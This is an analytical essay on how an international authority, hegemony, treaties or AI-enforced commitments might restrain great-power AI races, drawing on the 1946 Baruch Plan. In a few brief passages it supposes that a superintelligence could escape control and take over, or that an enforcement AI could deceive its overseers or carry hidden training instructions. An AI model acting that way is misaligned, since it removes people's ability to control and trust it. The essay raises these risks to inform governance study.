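Governments can abandon voluntary arrangements such as hotlines whenever they like, so some writers think the world will need an authority that can enforce rules on the great powers. In 2006, Bostrom named the general idea a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or a set of global rules with effective enforcement would all qualify.

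Under a singleton, a limit on AI would work much like a national law. Developers might still break it, but no government would be strong enough to defy it.

### One power far ahead

A singleton could emerge without anyone agreeing to it if one state gained a large enough lead. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this de facto hegemony. It could happen if the biggest developer keeps pulling further ahead, or if a state uses a temporary lead to make its dominance permanent. Tinnirello expects anarchy to push great powers to seek such dominance. A coalition might also achieve it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union could pool their resources and leave even other great powers with no hope of catching up.

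The leader could then forbid everyone else to build dangerous systems, and it would have time to be careful with its own. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes every precaution once its lead is large enough. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that agreed caps on AI might have the opposite effect, because they could keep many competitors level and close to a breakthrough.

But a state has to win the race before it can end it, and trying to win tempts it to cut corners and strike first. Nothing would then protect other countries from the winner. Even the winner might not be in charge, because a superintelligence that escaped control could end up at the top of the hierarchy, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

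The United States was briefly in a similar position when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic plants bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually sympathetic to pacifism, wanted America to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, give several reasons why the government made no such threat. The public was tired of war, officials thought their lead would last for years, and they expected the Soviet army to respond by invading much of Europe. Another reason was that the United States had few bombs, with fewer than 20 in 1947.

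Emery‑Xu and colleagues call this restraint and warn that the first state with transformative AI may show less of it. The word is a little generous, because imposing rules on the Soviet Union would have required enormous sacrifices. A state whose AI could disarm its rivals at little expense and with few soldiers would have fewer reasons to hold back.

### The Baruch Plan

The American government did offer to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to work out what the United States should propose. The group concluded that inspectors could not police rival governments. It recommended that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery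 and plant that could contribute to a bomb.

Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, countries could still do peaceful research and run power stations, using fuel that the group wrongly believed could be treated so that nobody could make weapons from it. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

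President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main terms were these:

- **Ownership.** The Authority would own or manage activities that could endanger world security, and license or inspect the rest. Private companies could mine and refine uranium.
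- **Offences.** A cable by the Australian foreign minister, Evatt, in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, gives Baruch's list: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence.
- **Punishment.** Penalties would be swift and certain, and could include atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.
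- **Timing.** The process would begin with a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages, and only if other countries accepted the charter without a veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already criticising the proposal on the veto in private.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust Stalin's courts to punish Soviet violators.

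Some Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan were substantive. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to reveal both at the start. The United States could then abandon the plan. Inspectors might also find targets for American bombers. And because America's friends had most of the votes at the United Nations, a Soviet scientific adviser expected the international authority to be "in reality, probably… American".

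On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the ban. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The commission ended in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, was much weaker (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

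The veto was only part of the enforcement problem. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council voted for it. If they weren't willing to fight, abolishing the veto would not help them. Baruch's plan would have removed a legal protection for violators, but the Authority still could not have overpowered the Soviet Union or the United States, so relations between them would have remained anarchic by the definition used here.

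Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and assumed the Soviet Union was years away from building one. By mid-1946, the two governments were negotiating largely for show.

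### What 1946 suggests about AI

Within a year of Hiroshima, it was official American policy to hand the most powerful weapon in the world to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1944. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that a frightening technology can quickly make radical ideas respectable. Their history also suggests that this support can be shallow, since Baruch's team backed international control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States, and lost interest when the Soviet Union rejected those terms.

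AI would be harder to put under such an authority than nuclear weapons, partly because businesses already use it so widely. Another reason is that a state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more, but nobody has found a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

The United States and China are much closer in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons, which probably makes a deal easier to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe think rough equality in both nuclear and conventional power might have made it easier to find terms that required equal sacrifices from each side. But in Gan's model of a pause, a close rival needs less time to cheat its way into the lead, so equality probably also makes a deal harder to keep.

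This evidence comes from a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The case is better evidence of how such a plan can fail than of how likely another is to fail.

### An international AI project

Governments could give an international agency anything from a modest licensing role to sole control of the most advanced AI. In civil aviation, shipping and parts of finance, countries require foreign firms to meet international standards before entering their markets. This could work for commercial AI, but an army does not need a foreign licence to use its own models. A stronger agency would control computing power, so nobody could start a very large training run without its permission.

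The most ambitious version would follow Oppenheimer's group and put development in a single international project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive inspection than a cap. Inspectors enforcing a cap must find out what a country is doing with its chips, while those protecting a monopoly only have to make sure that nobody outside the project has enough chips to compete with it. Oppenheimer's group had made a similar argument about uranium. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

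This advantage depends on the chips being scarce outside the project. If hospitals and factories needed large numbers of the same chips, inspectors would again have to check how each owner was using them. Better training methods would make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips a secret project needed. The monopoly would also need nearly every capable country to join, because a country that developed transformative AI outside it would give others a reason to follow, as *Global, selective, or both?* says of AI weapons.

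The great powers seem unlikely to found such a project soon. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which they limited the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. For example, they gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. An agreement among a few leading states to stop others from acquiring the technology has a much stronger precedent in the NPT, but would leave those states racing each other. An international project might have a better chance if AI became so expensive that even great powers preferred to share the cost.

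States would also worry that some members could take over the project and cut the others off, a danger that poorer countries would take particularly seriously. One technical answer is to split control, so that a large training run could start only if several governments each supplied a digital key. Another, as in Plan A, is to put the data centres where rival powers could destroy them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think keys are promising, but note that rivals would trust the keys only if they could examine how they worked, and that this knowledge would also help rivals interfere with them.

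### A treaty against war itself

Other proposals deal with war in general. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worry that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence might do so on its own. Under their treaty, governments would promise not to declare or fight wars against each other and would take complaints to the United Nations. An optional protocol would commit them to negotiating an end to civil wars, and a separate convention would ban cyberweapons and superintelligent weapons.

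The treaty would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it. Carayannis and Draper hope others would then follow, partly out of self-interest and partly to avoid looking uncivilised. They rely on a study by Giovanni Mantilla, which found that Britain and the United States accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war for both kinds of reason. If the treaty worked, it would make a rival's AI programme less frightening and so reduce the temptation to attack it.

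The UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, and the treaty would rely on the same United Nations to enforce the ban. A permanent member of the Security Council could still veto action against itself. Social pressure may work on governments that care about their reputation, but the early members might not be the ones that matter, since Carayannis and Draper count about 36 UN members without armed forces, nearly enough to bring the treaty into effect.

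They also hope that a superintelligence would see the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, even if the major powers had not signed it, and they suggest inviting the superintelligence to sign. Mantilla's evidence concerns British and American officials, so it is weak evidence of how a machine would react. A superintelligence would have no reason to obey the treaty unless it cared about human wishes, and in that case it could probably discover them without a treaty.

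A treaty that ended anarchy would have to disarm states and give a common body the means to defeat any that rearmed. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a detailed plan for this, including a world police force, in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). In 1961 the American and Soviet governments endorsed complete disarmament and a UN peace force in principle. But the United States wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet Union considered that spying, and the disarmament plan was never carried out.

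### Who would restrain the authority?

An authority powerful enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence could also coerce them in many other ways. Kant favoured a federation of states, but warned in 1795 that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". People can sometimes escape a tyrannical government by going abroad, and foreign rivals can weaken or defeat it, but under a world tyranny there would be no foreign country to flee to and no foreign rival. AI could make such a tyranny even more secure by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

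The risk of a higher authority falling into the wrong hands accumulates over time. If the chance were 1 per cent each year, it would be 63 per cent over a century. Supporters can reply that anarchy also carries a yearly risk, and that if an AI race is likely to kill everyone, even a risky authority may be the better choice. That is a reasonable argument for considering one, but nobody can estimate either risk well, and the choice may be irreversible.

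In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that anarchy and a world state both threaten people's security because each leaves someone's power unchecked. He proposes an alternative to both, which he calls negarchy, in which the members restrain one another and the institutions they share. His main example is the early United States. The states gave a common government limited powers, divided those powers among branches that could block each other, and kept their own militias. For about seventy years they avoided both war with one another and rule by a central despot.

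That record ended in a civil war, and millions of enslaved people had lived under tyranny throughout. The American states also had a common language and a recent common enemy, unlike the United States and China today. Still, Deudney's idea does not require a world government. He treats nuclear arms control as a form of mutual restraint that makes war less likely and limits the power of the few leaders who can order an attack. In a 2024 essay, he and Devanshu Singh extended his constitutional approach to superintelligence.

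Shared keys for training runs would be a restraint of this kind. Suppose each government with a key independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a useful one. If two governments must approve, a dangerous run has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead and a useful one has an 81 per cent chance. If five must approve, the chances fall to 0.001 per cent and 59 per cent. Extra keys therefore give more protection but cause more deadlock. For superintelligence that may be a good trade-off, because the safest response to a disagreement is often to wait.

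However, keys don't stop a government from building a secret data centre without them. Somebody would have to act to stop it, which is difficult in a system where everyone can block everyone else. Deudney's approach is therefore more convincing as a way to prevent a joint project from becoming a tyranny than as a way to deal with a great power that refuses to join.

### Promises that AI would keep

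AI might also let states bind themselves without a government over them. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would remove the commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one.

In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, the declining state could expect 56 a year from war and only 44 from waiting. If the rising state could irrevocably promise it 60 a year, both states would prefer peace. The rising state would keep 40 a year, more than the 24 it could expect from a war fought while it was still weak.

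Two governments might make such a promise by building an AI system together, giving it control over something they both need, such as the power supply to their largest data centres, and instructing it to enforce their agreement. But each government would need to be confident of several things before relying on the system.

Both sides would have to know how the system would behave in untested situations, including ones where it could gain by deceiving them. They would also have to know that nobody had hidden instructions in it during training. Cryptography can show that the system in use is the one they examined, but not that their examination found everything. A side that understood the system well enough to trust it might also learn how to trick it.

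The system would also have to be hard to switch off. If the rising state could disable it after becoming stronger, its promise would be no more credible than an ordinary one. But the agreement would also need a way to correct mistakes and adapt to new technology. If both governments could change it by consent, the stronger might threaten the weaker until it agreed, while a ban on changes might make a badly worded clause permanent.

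An AI that could enforce an agreement on two great powers against their will would itself be a higher authority, with all the dangers that involves. A system limited to a narrow task, such as cutting off power to data centres that broke a cap, would be easier to check but couldn't enforce much else. A system that could judge complicated disputes might need to be about as advanced as the AI the governments wanted to restrain, so they would have to cooperate for years before it could help them.

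Binding commitments could also make threats more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that such commitments would create new opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated nuclear retaliation, is an early example of handing a machine the decision to carry out a threat. A state might instruct an AI to attack if its rival trained a model above a certain size, and remove its own power to cancel the order. If the rival had already committed itself to training such a model, neither government could back down.
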